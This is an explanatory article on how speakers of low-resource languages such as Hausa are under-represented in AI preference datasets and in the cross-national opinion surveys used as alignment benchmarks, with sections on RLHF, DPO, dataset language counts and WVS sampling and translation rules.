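# Speakers of low-resource languages in preference data and opinion benchmarks

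## How people's judgments become an alignment target

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend or would approve. A large language model learns from text to predict and produce more text, but that alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further until its answers meet some standard. This standard is the alignment target, meaning the preferences, opinions or rules that developers train a model to match or that researchers judge it against. Some targets are written documents, while others come from people's choices between a model's answers or their replies to opinion surveys. The people whose choices or replies form a target are its reference population. Speakers of most of the world's 7,000 or so living languages contribute few of these choices and replies, and many who do contribute do so in English.

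### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, labelled data or software support, however many people speak it. Labelled data is text that people have marked, for example to show whether a sentence is angry or which of two answers is better. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "low-resource". *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviewed 150 papers on such languages and found definitions based on social and political circumstances, people and devices, data and tools, and how much say a community has in the technology. Lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8%, while lack of digitised text came to only 1.7%.

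In *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, Pava, Mullaney and colleagues use "low-resource" only for languages short of data, and "digitally disadvantaged" for those that lack things like keyboards, fonts and encodings. Welsh has good tools but modest amounts of text, while support for Mongolian's script is patchy despite sizable text collections. Both shortages matter for alignment, since people who cannot easily type a language will struggle to write prompts in it.

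A language can have many speakers and still have both shortages. More than 94 million people speak Hausa, mostly in northern Nigeria and southern Niger, according to *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech-translation benchmark. *HausaNLP* (2025), a review of language technology for Hausa, gives about 200 million, including 80 million who learned it as a second language. Even the lower estimate makes Hausa a major language, yet W3Techs' *Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains* (2026) reports it on less than 0.1% of the websites whose language the survey could identify.

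Irish has far fewer speakers than Hausa but more research papers. A table in Cohere For AI's *Accelerating multilingual AI through open science*, with figures from 2022, lists Irish with 0.2 million speakers and 5,235 research papers per million speakers, and Hausa with 70 million speakers and 1.5 papers per million. Per-speaker ratios make small languages look better studied, but these figures still imply totals of roughly a thousand papers on Irish and a hundred on Hausa.

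Only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, the open web archive from which many developers start, are in an African language, according to Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026). This count misses some text because the archive recognises just 28 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages, and a Hausa page that its software mislabels as Arabic would not turn up in a search for Hausa. The amount of text also varies among low-resource languages. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) found about 40 times as much text in Hausa as in Fongbe.

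A language can have plenty of text but few recorded human judgments. Persian accounts for 0.70% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, and one Persian collection has 72.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with the 1.54 billion tokens of Hausa that Issaka, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered in *The African Languages Lab*. Yet Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, list preference data among the things Persian is short of and propose calling the language "annotation-scarce".

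### From comparisons to a changed model

Preference data record which of two or more model responses a person, or a model used in place of a person, judged better. To create a record, a developer has a model write two responses to a prompt, shows them to an annotator and stores the choice. Instruction data instead pair a prompt with an example answer for the model to imitate, with no comparison between answers.

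No developer can ask people about every response a model might write. The usual solution is a reward model, which learns from the stored comparisons to give any response a score. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, for ranking things from paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_a) - r(x,\,y_b))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the two responses, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left side is the probability that the annotator picks $y_a$. The reward model gives response $y$ to the prompt the score $r(x, y)$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when they are equal and about 73% when $y_a$ scores one point higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual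 choices as probable as possible.

The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical fact about the penalised training just described: for the language model that does best at it, the scores satisfy

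$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that this model gives the response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $c(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and $c(x)$ cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains contains only probabilities from the two language models, so the comparisons can train the language model directly. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

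Neither method, in its standard form, accounts for who made each choice, so the score $r$ does not depend on the annotator, her language or her country. If two groups disagree about the same pair of responses, one score per response cannot fit both groups' preferences. The best fit makes the predicted probability that $y_a$ is chosen equal to the overall share of annotators who chose it. A small group can therefore narrow the gap between the scores without changing which response scores higher, and further training then favours the response that the larger group preferred.

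In practice, groups often judge different prompts altogether. If nearly all the comparisons are in English, the reward model still scores responses in Hausa, but those scores are mostly extrapolated from what English-language annotators liked. How good they are has to be tested. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examined a model from the AI company Anthropic whose human feedback came primarily from North Americans, primarily in English. The demographics of the people who gave the feedback roughly matched the US census. Anthropic also trained the model on a short list of written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

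### From survey answers to a distribution

To test a model with an opinion benchmark, researchers give it survey questions about politics, religion or work that people have already answered, and compare its answers with theirs. Preference data, by contrast, records what people think of a model's answers.

Durmus and colleagues built their benchmark from 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each option and the share of respondents in each country who chose it. They compared the two distributions using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no option in common. They subtracted the distance from 1 to get a similarity, then averaged over questions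 to get one score per country.

One survey question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of American, 48.67% of Turkish and 83.08% of Russian respondents chose it. A developer could also use the survey shares as a training target, adjusting the model until its probabilities approach them.

The aim behind such a comparison is distributional pluralism, which means that a model's answers should have the same distribution as those of a reference population. The term comes from Sorensen and colleagues. Their paper, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), distinguishes this aim from two others, that a single response should lay out the range of reasonable views and that users should be able to steer a model towards a particular view. Preference training can work against distributional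 pluralism. Durmus and colleagues note that after RLHF, models tend to distribute probability over the answer options less evenly than before.

Matching a population requires a decision about which population. For a question $q$ with answer options $o$, the target is a weighted mixture:

$$P^{*}(o \mid q) = \sum_{g} w_g \, P_g(o \mid q)$$

Each $g$ is a group of people, $P_g(o \mid q)$ is the share of that group choosing option $o$, and $w_g$ is the group's weight in the mixture. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. $P^{*}$ is the distribution the model should match.

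Choosing the reference population therefore means choosing how much weight each group gets. If every adult in the world counts equally, populous countries get a large weight. If every country counts equally, Niger gets as much weight as India. Weighting by internet use shifts the target towards people who are online, and leaving a group out gives it zero weight. The formula gives no reason to prefer any of these choices, and it doesn't establish that matching a population's opinions is desirable. A model that faithfully reproduces those opinions also reproduces the population's prejudices.

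For each country, Durmus and colleagues divided the number of respondents who chose an option by the number who answered the question. This also weights each language community within the country by its share of those respondents, which may differ from its share of the population. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that a national average conceals variation within a country.

### Language, country and culture

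Nigeria's official language is English, but its people also speak Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, and more than 500 native languages, the largest of which include Hausa, Yorùbá and Igbo. An average for Nigeria pools all of these speakers, whereas an average for Hausa speakers would include people in Niger and leave out most people in Lagos. Neither group is a culture in the sense of people who share customs and beliefs. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa as a second language, and a trader who learned it for business may not share the outlook of a family in Kano that has always spoken it at home.

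The language of a question and the country it concerns also affect a model's accuracy differently. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately. Native speakers wrote 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Pidgin about official population and health statistics, and translated them into English. The researchers put every question to eight models in all five languages, about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in turn. In English, the models averaged 49–50% correct on the British and American questions and 20% on the Nigerian ones. Asking in Yorùbá instead lowered accuracy by 9 points on the Nigerian questions and by 22–24 points on the British and American ones, where accuracy was higher in English and had further to fall.

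These questions test facts, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian items come from a single survey report, so the results do not carry over to opinions. Results may also differ for questions about culture. Afolabi and colleagues cite an earlier test of everyday African culture in which the language of the question mattered more than missing knowledge. Answering in fluent Hausa does not show that a model knows Nigeria, let alone that it reflects what Hausa speakers think.

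### Where a speaker can drop out

Between a speaker's opinion and a trained model there are six places where the opinion can disappear or change.

1. Recruitment. A project may never ask her, because it hires through a website or in a city that few speakers of her language use.
2. The language of the task. She may be able to take part only in English. Her choice then counts as a judgment of English text, and neighbours who speak only Hausa stay out entirely.
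3. Translation. A Hausa version of a question or response can be stronger, vaguer or odder than the original, in which case she is not answering what the English speakers answered.
4. The responses on offer. If a model writes two clumsy answers in Hausa, she can mark the less clumsy one, but the record has no room for the answer she wanted. Survey options limit her in the same way.
5. Weighting. Her group may supply so few judgments that they hardly move the total. Analysts can give a small group more weight, at the price of leaning harder on a few people. They cannot do this for a group that gave no answers, because $P_g$ is then unknown.
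6. The developer's use of the data. A company may train on her judgments, filter them out, keep them for testing or never download them, and the publication of a dataset does not settle which.

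## Which languages appear in preference datasets

Readers can check the first two places on that list, recruitment and the language of the task, in the preference datasets that researchers, companies and one government have published. Their makers recruited raters in very different ways, so the datasets differ in which languages they include.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people on Prolific, a website where researchers hire study participants, to talk with 21 language models and score the answers. Visitors to LMArena's website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a release of about 140,000 of these votes from April to July 2025. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site that the French government has run since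 October 2024.

*INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) presents an Indonesian dataset for which native speakers wrote prompts and judged five models' answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2026) presents the Community Alignment dataset, collected from annotators in five countries. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) combines HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of human judgments, with LMArena's votes and other data to train a reward model for many languages.

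| Dataset | Year | Size | Languages | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (historical) | 2024 | 68,371 scored responses | English speakers only | 1,500 paid Prolific workers, born in 75 countries |
| Arena 140K | 2025 | About 140,000 votes | 126 languages, 52% English | Visitors to LMArena's site |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | About 40,000 comparisons | 13 languages | Human annotators |
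| IndoPref | 2025 | 4,099 comparisons | Indonesian only | Two groups of native speakers |
| Community Alignment | 2026 | 233,319 comparisons | Several | Annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| compar:IA | 2026 | Over 250,000 votes | 89% French, 9% English | Unpaid visitors to a state website |

PRISM, whose conversations date from late 2023, is now a historical dataset, as are two well-known earlier collections, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) and OpenAssistant Conversations (2023). Zhang and colleagues call the annotators of both earlier collections unrepresentative.

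The table gives dataset sizes in different units. A PRISM participant scored up to four responses to their first prompt, and four scores can be converted into six comparisons. IndoPref has 522 prompts with five responses each, which allows up to 5,220 comparisons, so the 4,099 it contains cover far fewer topics than 4,099 separate conversations would. An Arena vote is a single comparison, but one visitor can cast many votes.

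### What the counts conceal

PRISM's 75 countries are participants' countries of birth, so a woman born in Lagos who now lives in London counts towards Nigeria. Participants had to speak English, and they needed a fair command of the written language to write their own prompts, describe their values in a short profile, set out how an AI model ought to behave and explain what was good or bad about each conversation. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample skews White, Western and educated.

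The people who were left out can still end up with a preference that somebody else supplied. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, to try out models trained on the original scores. One of these models had learned a separate set of numbers for each participant, to adapt its answers to her, and a generic set for everyone else. The generic set captures what the participants' preferences had in common. A Hausa speaker who never took part would therefore get answers shaped by the shared tastes of 1,500 English speakers. (Adapting to individuals turned out to matter little in this experiment: participants liked the personalised model only slightly better than one trained on everybody's scores together.)

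LMArena's release looks much broader. Anugraha and colleagues report 126 languages, with English at 52%, Polish at 10%, Russian at 7% and Chinese at 5%, which leaves about a quarter for the other 122. LMArena itself charts only the 15 most common languages. Anugraha and colleagues also break down the 20,440 votes they kept for training, which gives a rough guide to the rest. They sort languages on a scale that Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2020, from class 5 for the languages with the most data to class 0 for those with the least.

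The eight languages in class 5 have 15,426 of these votes, the 18 in class 4 have 4,722, and the 22 in class 3 have 227. The 21 languages in the bottom three classes share 33 votes, with one vote for each of the four languages in class 2. Klingon, which is not on the scale, also has one vote. The published classes add up to 31 fewer votes than the stated total, so the bottom three classes could have as many as 64.

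The original release must contain more than this, because Anugraha and colleagues filtered it heavily. They first removed votes with no defined language, which cut the total from 135,634 to 120,339. Some of the removed votes may well have been in languages that the labelling software did not recognise. Next, a large model judged each pair under three set-ups: with instructions and reasoning in English, with instructions in the user's language and reasoning in English, and with both in the user's language. They kept a vote only if the model's judgement matched it all three times. Finally, they dropped votes that a smaller model could predict consistently, because training on these would add little.

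The filtering kept about one vote in six. If it kept the same share in every language, the 21 languages with the fewest votes would have started with about 200 of the 120,000 votes. They may have started with more, since the large model is more likely to mispredict votes in languages it handles poorly. The procedure makes sense for building a clean training set, but it discards votes the model does not predict, whether they reflect a speaker's real preference or a misclick.

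When a language has only a few votes, they may also all come from one person. LMArena lets visitors continue a conversation after voting and vote again on a new pair of models. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, but the longest session contains 118. LMArena counts each session only once when it calculates language shares, but the release includes every vote. A few long sessions make no difference in English, but if a language has two votes, both could come from the same session.

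Anugraha and colleagues describe their reward model as trained on 72 languages, the broadest coverage so far. They say in an appendix that most of this diversity comes from the Arena votes and that most of the low-resource languages have only one or two examples. The full training set of 100,000 examples has only 33 in the three lowest resource classes, none of them from HelpSteer3-Preference. Of the 15,936 remaining HelpSteer3 examples, 95% are in six class 5 languages, and the lowest class is class 3, with 46 examples in one language.

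### The datasets behind open models

Many people who train a model with DPO download ready-made preference pairs. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five such datasets, chosen because they appear often in research papers and on dataset-sharing sites: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs. A language model labelled the language of every prompt, and by its labels four of the five datasets are 96–99% English. TuluDPO, the largest with 272,898 pairs, is about 12% non-English, which is about 33,000 pairs, mainly in French and German.

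These percentages describe prompts, and much of this data had no human raters whose language could be recorded. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, and the rejected answers in Code-Preference-Pairs are programs with bugs inserted on purpose. HelpSteer2, by contrast, uses scores from more than 1,000 human annotators. Using models as judges has not brought low-resource languages into these datasets either.

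Djuhera and colleagues then selected the best pairs from all five datasets to make a new one, UltraMix. They ignored language when selecting pairs because they found that it does not correlate significantly with performance after training. But they measured performance on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, all with questions in English, so a model could get much worse at Hausa without any change in its scores. The finding therefore supports ignoring language only when building an English assistant.

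Their selection also relied on the reward model FsfairX, which other researchers had trained on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and other preference data. It scored the rejected response higher in 20–30% of pairs in the four general datasets, and UltraMix excludes those pairs. Many of them are probably bad records, such as arbitrary choices between nearly identical answers. But in a language that the reward model handles poorly, a disagreement could just as well mean that the original choice was right. This hardly matters here because there are so few non-English pairs, but it would matter if someone applied the same method to Yorùbá data.

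### Why speakers are missing

A project that hires through a crowdwork platform can reach only the people who are on it. Kirk and colleagues found that Prolific's workforce outside the United States and Britain skews strongly towards Europe and North America, and that a few countries dominate the workforce of whole continents. In response, they opened separate studies in the 33 countries where Prolific had more than one eligible worker, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar number of places. A project can do little more than this from inside such a platform, because quotas only rebalance the people who have already signed up.

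Britain and the United States were also the only countries for which Prolific offered census-matched samples. Each sample needed 300 people, so the two countries supply about two fifths of PRISM's participants. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this tilts the dataset towards two nations that AI research already over-represents, but they accepted this to get a sample that reflects at least some national population.

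Language narrows the pool further. A project that accepts answers in Hausa needs people who can read Hausa to check them, which is harder to arrange than translating the instructions. compar:IA offers weak evidence that the language of a website matters too. In November 2025 its operators began adapting the interface to other languages, starting with Denmark. By February 2026 the site had 1,240 prompts in Danish, more than in German or Italian, which have many times more speakers. Publicity in Denmark may explain some of this.

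Anugraha and colleagues call human judgments expensive and time-consuming to collect, but the raters' pay is often a small part of the expense. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which comes to £10.50 each, or about 23 pence per scored response. Fixed costs weigh more on a small language because they are spread over fewer judgments. Suppose that preparing a language costs £5,000 for translated instructions, a trial run and somebody to check the results. This adds 10 pence per judgment if 50,000 are collected, but £10 if only 500 are. A developer who wants the most comparisons for a fixed budget will therefore keep adding English ones.

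When models write a language poorly, it is also hard to collect the preference data that would improve them. If two responses are both full of errors, a rater may pick one more or less at random. If the choices split evenly, the reward model learns only that neither response is better, however many times people judge the pair. LMArena lets visitors reject both responses, which at least records that they were bad, but DPO cannot use such a vote because it supplies no chosen response.

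This obstacle should shrink as models improve. PRISM's participants judged models from 2023, and someone collecting Hausa comparisons today would have better text to show raters. But fluent responses do not solve the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers in English tend to express similar values, and a rater cannot choose a view that none of the answers expresses.

Open websites don't need to hire annotators, but their data comes from whoever happens to visit. Polish has about 40 million speakers, fewer than half of even the lower estimate for Hausa, but Polish speakers cast about a tenth of the votes in LMArena's release. LMArena does not explain why. A newspaper article or a popular video could be enough to produce that share, and nothing in the site's design would correct it. Termignon and colleagues say that compar:IA's visitors also tend to be people already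 interested in AI or digital tools, and that its outreach through schools and institutions reinforces this. Natural science and education together account for 32% of the topics in its prompts.

These obstacles reinforce one another. Hausa speakers do not visit a site that answers them badly in Hausa, so its operators get no Hausa votes and have little reason to translate the interface. Paying Hausa-speaking raters breaks this cycle only if the developer can find them and show them decent responses.

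### French and Indonesian

compar:IA began inside the French civil service with a practical question, how to give developers easier access to French text for training without infringing copyright. The Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run it together. A visitor needs no account. She ticks a box to agree to the reuse of her data, types whatever she likes, reads two unlabelled answers and votes, and only then learns which models wrote them. More than 300,000 people had visited by February 2026. Pix, a national platform for digital skills, has put the site into its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expect over 1.5 million students to use it through that course this year.

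The result is one of the largest open collections of judgments in French, but it has two weaknesses that matter for alignment. Visitors to the site are not asked who they are, so a developer who wanted to give Senegalese users more weight could not identify them. The licence is open, but answers written by proprietary models and some open ones may be used only for analysis and evaluation, not for training.

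The site has also collected little in the other languages spoken in France. The prompts include 384 in Arabic and 259 in Latin, and no regional language of France is among the ten most common languages. The site is public and in French, and it collects mainly French, as intended.

IndoPref is smaller and more controlled. Native speakers wrote many of its 522 prompts from scratch and adapted others from Indonesian teaching materials, websites, articles and essays. Two groups of native annotators then rated every Indonesian response for relevance and fluency and picked the best response to each prompt. According to Wiyono and colleagues, most earlier multilingual datasets started from translated English prompts. IndoPref counts as native-language data because native speakers supplied both the prompts and the judgments, even though models wrote the responses.

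The two groups agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. Wiyono and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable data. It is weaker evidence of what Indonesians want because, as they concede, the annotators were few and came from a narrow range of backgrounds. People with similar schooling are likely to agree about grammar, and speakers of a language differ much less about relevance and fluency than they would about religion or the family.

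French and Indonesian lacked open records of human judgment but, unlike Hausa, are not short of text. Over 200 million people speak Indonesian, researchers had been publishing Indonesian benchmarks since 2020, and five existing models could write the language well enough to give annotators a real choice. French and Indonesian are therefore closer to Persian, the "annotation-scarce" language of the previous section, than to Hausa or Fongbe.

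Danish, which has about six million speakers, became compar:IA's next language because of a partnership with Denmark. Hausa has many times more speakers but no such arrangement with compar:IA, which suggests that the number of speakers doesn't determine which languages are added. Termignon and colleagues thank national research bodies, the national library, universities, school networks and several technology companies for their help, and the site now uses public money to pay for the answers its models generate. The Danish expansion had a similar institution to rely on. Three languages are a small sample, but each had an organisation that saw the language as its responsibility and had people to work on it.

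States usually give priority to their official language. Nigeria's is English, so a Nigerian version of compar:IA might well collect English unless its sponsors decided otherwise. A dataset in a national language can also leave out the country's other languages. Indonesia has more than 700 languages, but IndoPref covers only Indonesian. A Javanese speaker can take part only in Indonesian, much as a Hausa speaker could join PRISM in English.

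The French site's code is open and would work in any language. Neither software nor money is the main difficulty in copying the site. Its operators aim for tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new European language, and they say that others could use the software wherever preference data are scarce. IndoPref needed only a few hundred prompts and some annotators, with no public website. Its approach looks more realistic for most low-resource languages, as long as people using the data don't treat a few annotators as representative of the whole population.

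### The data that companies keep

This section covers only data that anyone can download. According to Djuhera and colleagues, the developers of most frontier models don't disclose the preference pairs they used. Termignon and colleagues think companies with proprietary systems probably collect large amounts of multilingual interaction data, which outsiders cannot use. Durmus and colleagues described the raters behind one Anthropic model in 2023, but that is little evidence of how Anthropic recruits raters now. Meta has described the annotators of its published dataset, Community Alignment, but that description doesn't cover the people who judged the rest of the data behind Meta's own assistants.

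The open datasets cannot fill this gap. English makes up almost all of UltraFeedback, half of LMArena's release and 9% of compar:IA, depending on who collected the data and how. A company could have a far better spread of languages than any of them if it pays native speakers in 50 countries, or a worse one if it hires through one office in California. Users' reactions inside a chatbot are another source and may include a lot of Hausa.

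To tell how well a preference dataset represents speakers of a language, an outsider would need the number of judgments in each language, the number of people who made them and where those people live. It would also help to know whether they judged text originally written in their language or translated from English. A list of supported languages, such as the 126 in the Arena release, is not enough on its own.

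## Whom cross-national opinion surveys reach, and in which languages

The surveys behind opinion benchmarks reach many people who never appear in preference datasets. An interviewer usually visits respondents at home and reads the questions aloud, so they need neither a computer nor the ability to write. The World Values Survey (WVS) interviewed 1,237 adults in Nigeria in December 2017 and January 2018. According to the World Values Survey (2024) documentation, about half of them lived in rural areas, and 320 (26%) were illiterate and so could not have written the prompts that PRISM required. The Nigerian sample is nearly as large as PRISM's worldwide sample.

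An interviewer still needs to share a language with the respondent, and preferably have a questionnaire in that language. Survey organisations have rules about this and record the language of each interview. Benchmarks built from surveys have mostly left that information out.

### Choosing countries and people

The World Values Survey (WVS) is a network of social scientists who have surveyed people's values since 1981. Durmus and colleagues took their WVS questions from its seventh wave. The 2022 data release for that wave lists 64 countries and territories, though the organisers had hoped for 80 countries. Each country needs a research team and funding for fieldwork, which the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation paid for in Nigeria. Eight of the 64 are in Africa, and only Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe are south of the Sahara. The list leaves out India. It also leaves out Niger, so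 the WVS figures don't include Hausa speakers there.

Staff at the Pew Research Center choose the countries and write the questions for the Global Attitudes surveys, then hire local firms to do the interviews. Durmus and colleagues summarise Pew's methods in an appendix but mention no rule there about which languages the interviewers must offer.

Some researchers instead use the Integrated Values Survey, which merges the WVS with the European Values Study, a sister project with many of the same questions. The two projects have worked together since 2017, with the European project responsible for Europe (World Values Survey, *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset*, 2020). The merger therefore adds Europeans but no Hausa speakers. Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys more than 30 African countries, including Niger, is the most useful of these sources for African languages.

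All these organisations aim for probability samples, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. Social Weather Stations, a polling organisation in Quezon City, carried out the WVS fieldwork in the Philippines and reported on it in *World Values Survey 7* (2020). It first drew 120 neighbourhoods at random, giving larger ones a better chance. In each one, interviewers started from a landmark such as a school or chapel, called at households at fixed intervals and used a table to pick one adult at random. Because interviewers don't choose whom to question and people can't volunteer, statisticians can calculate how far the results are likely to be from the views of the whole population, which they cannot do for visitors to LMArena.

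Cross-national surveys sometimes miss places where minority languages are spoken. According to the technical details for *Wave 7* of the World Values Survey, the Myanmar team left out Kachin, Kayah, Chin and Rakhine states, which hold 9% of the population and all have minority languages of their own. The team cited fighting in some of these states and, in others, populations too small to justify the cost. In Guatemala, the World Values Survey team could not afford to visit the most remote towns, so interviewers used convenience sampling, approaching people at markets on market days and in other public places. Many of Guatemala's speakers of Mayan languages live in remote towns like these.

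Interviewing people at home also has a drawback. In a quarter of the Nigerian interviews, other people could follow the conversation, which may have affected the answers about religion or marriage. But the 2018 survey was much better than the one in 1990, when 90% of the 1,001 Nigerian interviews were with urban and literate people, according to IHSN, a network that catalogues household surveys.

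### The 15% rule

The World Values Survey (WVS) supplies its questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. Each national team must then have it translated into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) describes the rule as covering first languages. The difference matters for Nigerian Pidgin, which many people use daily but did not grow up speaking.

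If only first languages count, no country can have more than six that qualify, because seven languages at 15 percent each would exceed 100 percent. The number of speakers a language needs also rises with the country's population. In Nigeria, which has over 200 million people, a language could have 30 million speakers and still not qualify. In Andorra, about 12,000 speakers would be enough.

The rule is a minimum, and some teams do more. In the Philippines, only Filipino (35% of the population) and Cebuano (24%) met the threshold. After Social Weather Stations drew its sample of 120 neighbourhoods, it checked which languages people spoke there and added Iluko, Hiligaynon, Bicol, Waray and Tausug. These five are the languages of about a quarter of Filipinos, though Tausug accounts for only 1%. The country has more than 170 languages and dialects.

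According to the Philippine report, interviewers identified 2,661 eligible people and failed to interview six of them because of a "respondent language problem". Social Weather Stations counted the six as non-response, along with people who were out or refused. When an interview fell through, the interviewer continued along the route until they had completed ten interviews in the neighbourhood. The survey therefore still reached its target of 1,200, with speakers of the seven languages offered replacing people who spoke none of them.

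The loss of six people out of 2,661 is tiny, but it would probably have been larger if the team had used only the two languages the rule required. Even then, many speakers of the other five could presumably have managed an interview in Filipino or Cebuano.

Myanmar's team translated the questionnaire into Burmese only. Its instructions let interviewers replace a respondent who refused, broke off the interview or was away for a long time, but did not list language as a reason. The team planned 156 interviews in Shan State, where many people speak Shan. Interviewers had no proper way to record that a villager could not follow the questions in Burmese, so a count like the Philippine one may not exist.

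### Nigeria and Ethiopia under the rule

The Nigerian team recorded the language of each interview and the language each respondent spoke at home. The table combines the interview counts with a second World Values Survey (2024) record, which covers home languages. The last column gives the margin of error for each group of home speakers, calculated with the formula in the next subsection.

| Language | Spoke it at home | Gave the interview in it | Margin for home speakers |
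|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 417 (33.7%) | 352 (28.5%) | ±5 points |
| Yorùbá | 297 (24.0%) | 170 (13.7%) | ±6 points |
| Igbo | 142 (11.5%) | 40 (3.2%) | ±8 points |
| English | 130 (10.5%) | 675 (54.6%) | ±9 points |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 62 (5.0%) | 0 | ±12 points |
| Tiv | 18 (1.5%) | 0 | ±23 points |
| Other languages | 167 (13.5%) | 0 | – |

These are counts of people in the sample, and IHSN warns against reading them as population shares. As a rough guide, Hausa and Yorùbá pass the 15% threshold and Igbo does not, but the team translated the questionnaire into Igbo anyway. The World Values Survey (2024) study page lists versions in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, and none in Pidgin or Tiv.

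One in five respondents (247) spoke a language at home that had no questionnaire. They are in the data because they could manage an interview in English or one of the three translations. People who could not may be missing, and the sample does not show how many.

Only 130 people spoke English at home, but 675 were interviewed in it. At least 541 people, or 44% of the sample, must have answered in English although they spoke another language at home. Many of them could have used a questionnaire in their own language. For example, 142 people spoke Igbo at home, but only 40 interviews were in Igbo. People who went to school in English may find it easier to discuss politics in English, or interviewers may have preferred it, but the published counts aren't enough to tell which. The previous wave had a similar pattern, with 53.6% of 1,759 interviews in English and 28.8% in Hausa, according to IHSN's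 *Language in which interview was conducted (V257)*.

These respondents are better represented than the people PRISM left out, because the survey recorded their opinions. But even if a questionnaire was translated into a language, speakers of that language may not have answered in it.

In Ethiopia, a larger share of the sample had no questionnaire in their home language. The World Values Survey (2023) record has 1,230 respondents, of whom 43.2% spoke Amharic at home, 17.3% Oromo, 9% Tigrinya, 6.7% Somali, 6.3% Sidama and 4.3% Afar. The survey's study page lists questionnaires in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, so here too the team included one language below the threshold, Tigrinya. The other 375 respondents, or 30%, spoke Somali, Sidama, Afar or another language at home.

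### What 120 people can show

A language group can take part in a survey and still be too small to study. The margin of error for a percentage $p$ from a simple random sample of $n$ people, at 95% confidence, is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is widest when $p$, the share of respondents giving a particular answer, is 50%. For a sample of 1,200 people, it is then 2.8 percentage points either way. If 10% of the sample speaks a given language, that group has only 120 people, and its margin is 8.9 points. If half of them say that divorce is justifiable, the true figure for speakers of the language could easily be anywhere from 41% to 59%.

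Even this is optimistic, because survey teams do not draw people one by one from the whole country. In Myanmar they planned 12 interviews in each village or urban ward. Speakers of a small language tend to live near one another, so 120 of them might come from only ten villages, and neighbours often think alike. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, roughly

$$d = 1 + (b-1)\rho$$

where $b$ is the number of interviews in each place and $\rho$ measures how similar neighbours' answers are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' to 1 for identical. With 12 interviews per village and a $\rho$ of 0.1, $d$ is 2.1. The 120 people are then worth about 57 independent ones, and the margin grows to 13 points.

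The WVS's written rules allow for this. They require an effective sample of at least 1,200 in most countries (1,000 in those with fewer than two million people, and 1,500 in very large and diverse ones), so a team that clusters its interviews should conduct more than the minimum. Nigeria's 1,237 interviews left almost no allowance for clustering. Myanmar's team reported a design effect of only 1.02, but it calculated this from the survey weights alone and left out the similarity between neighbours' answers, which varies from question to question.

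To halve its margin of error, a survey needs four times as many people. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, that would mean 4,800 interviews nationwide to reach 480 speakers. It is cheaper to interview extra people from the small group and give each less weight in the national figure. Social Weather Stations did this by region. It interviewed 300 people in each of four areas, regardless of population, for a margin of about 6 points in each. A team could do the same for languages.

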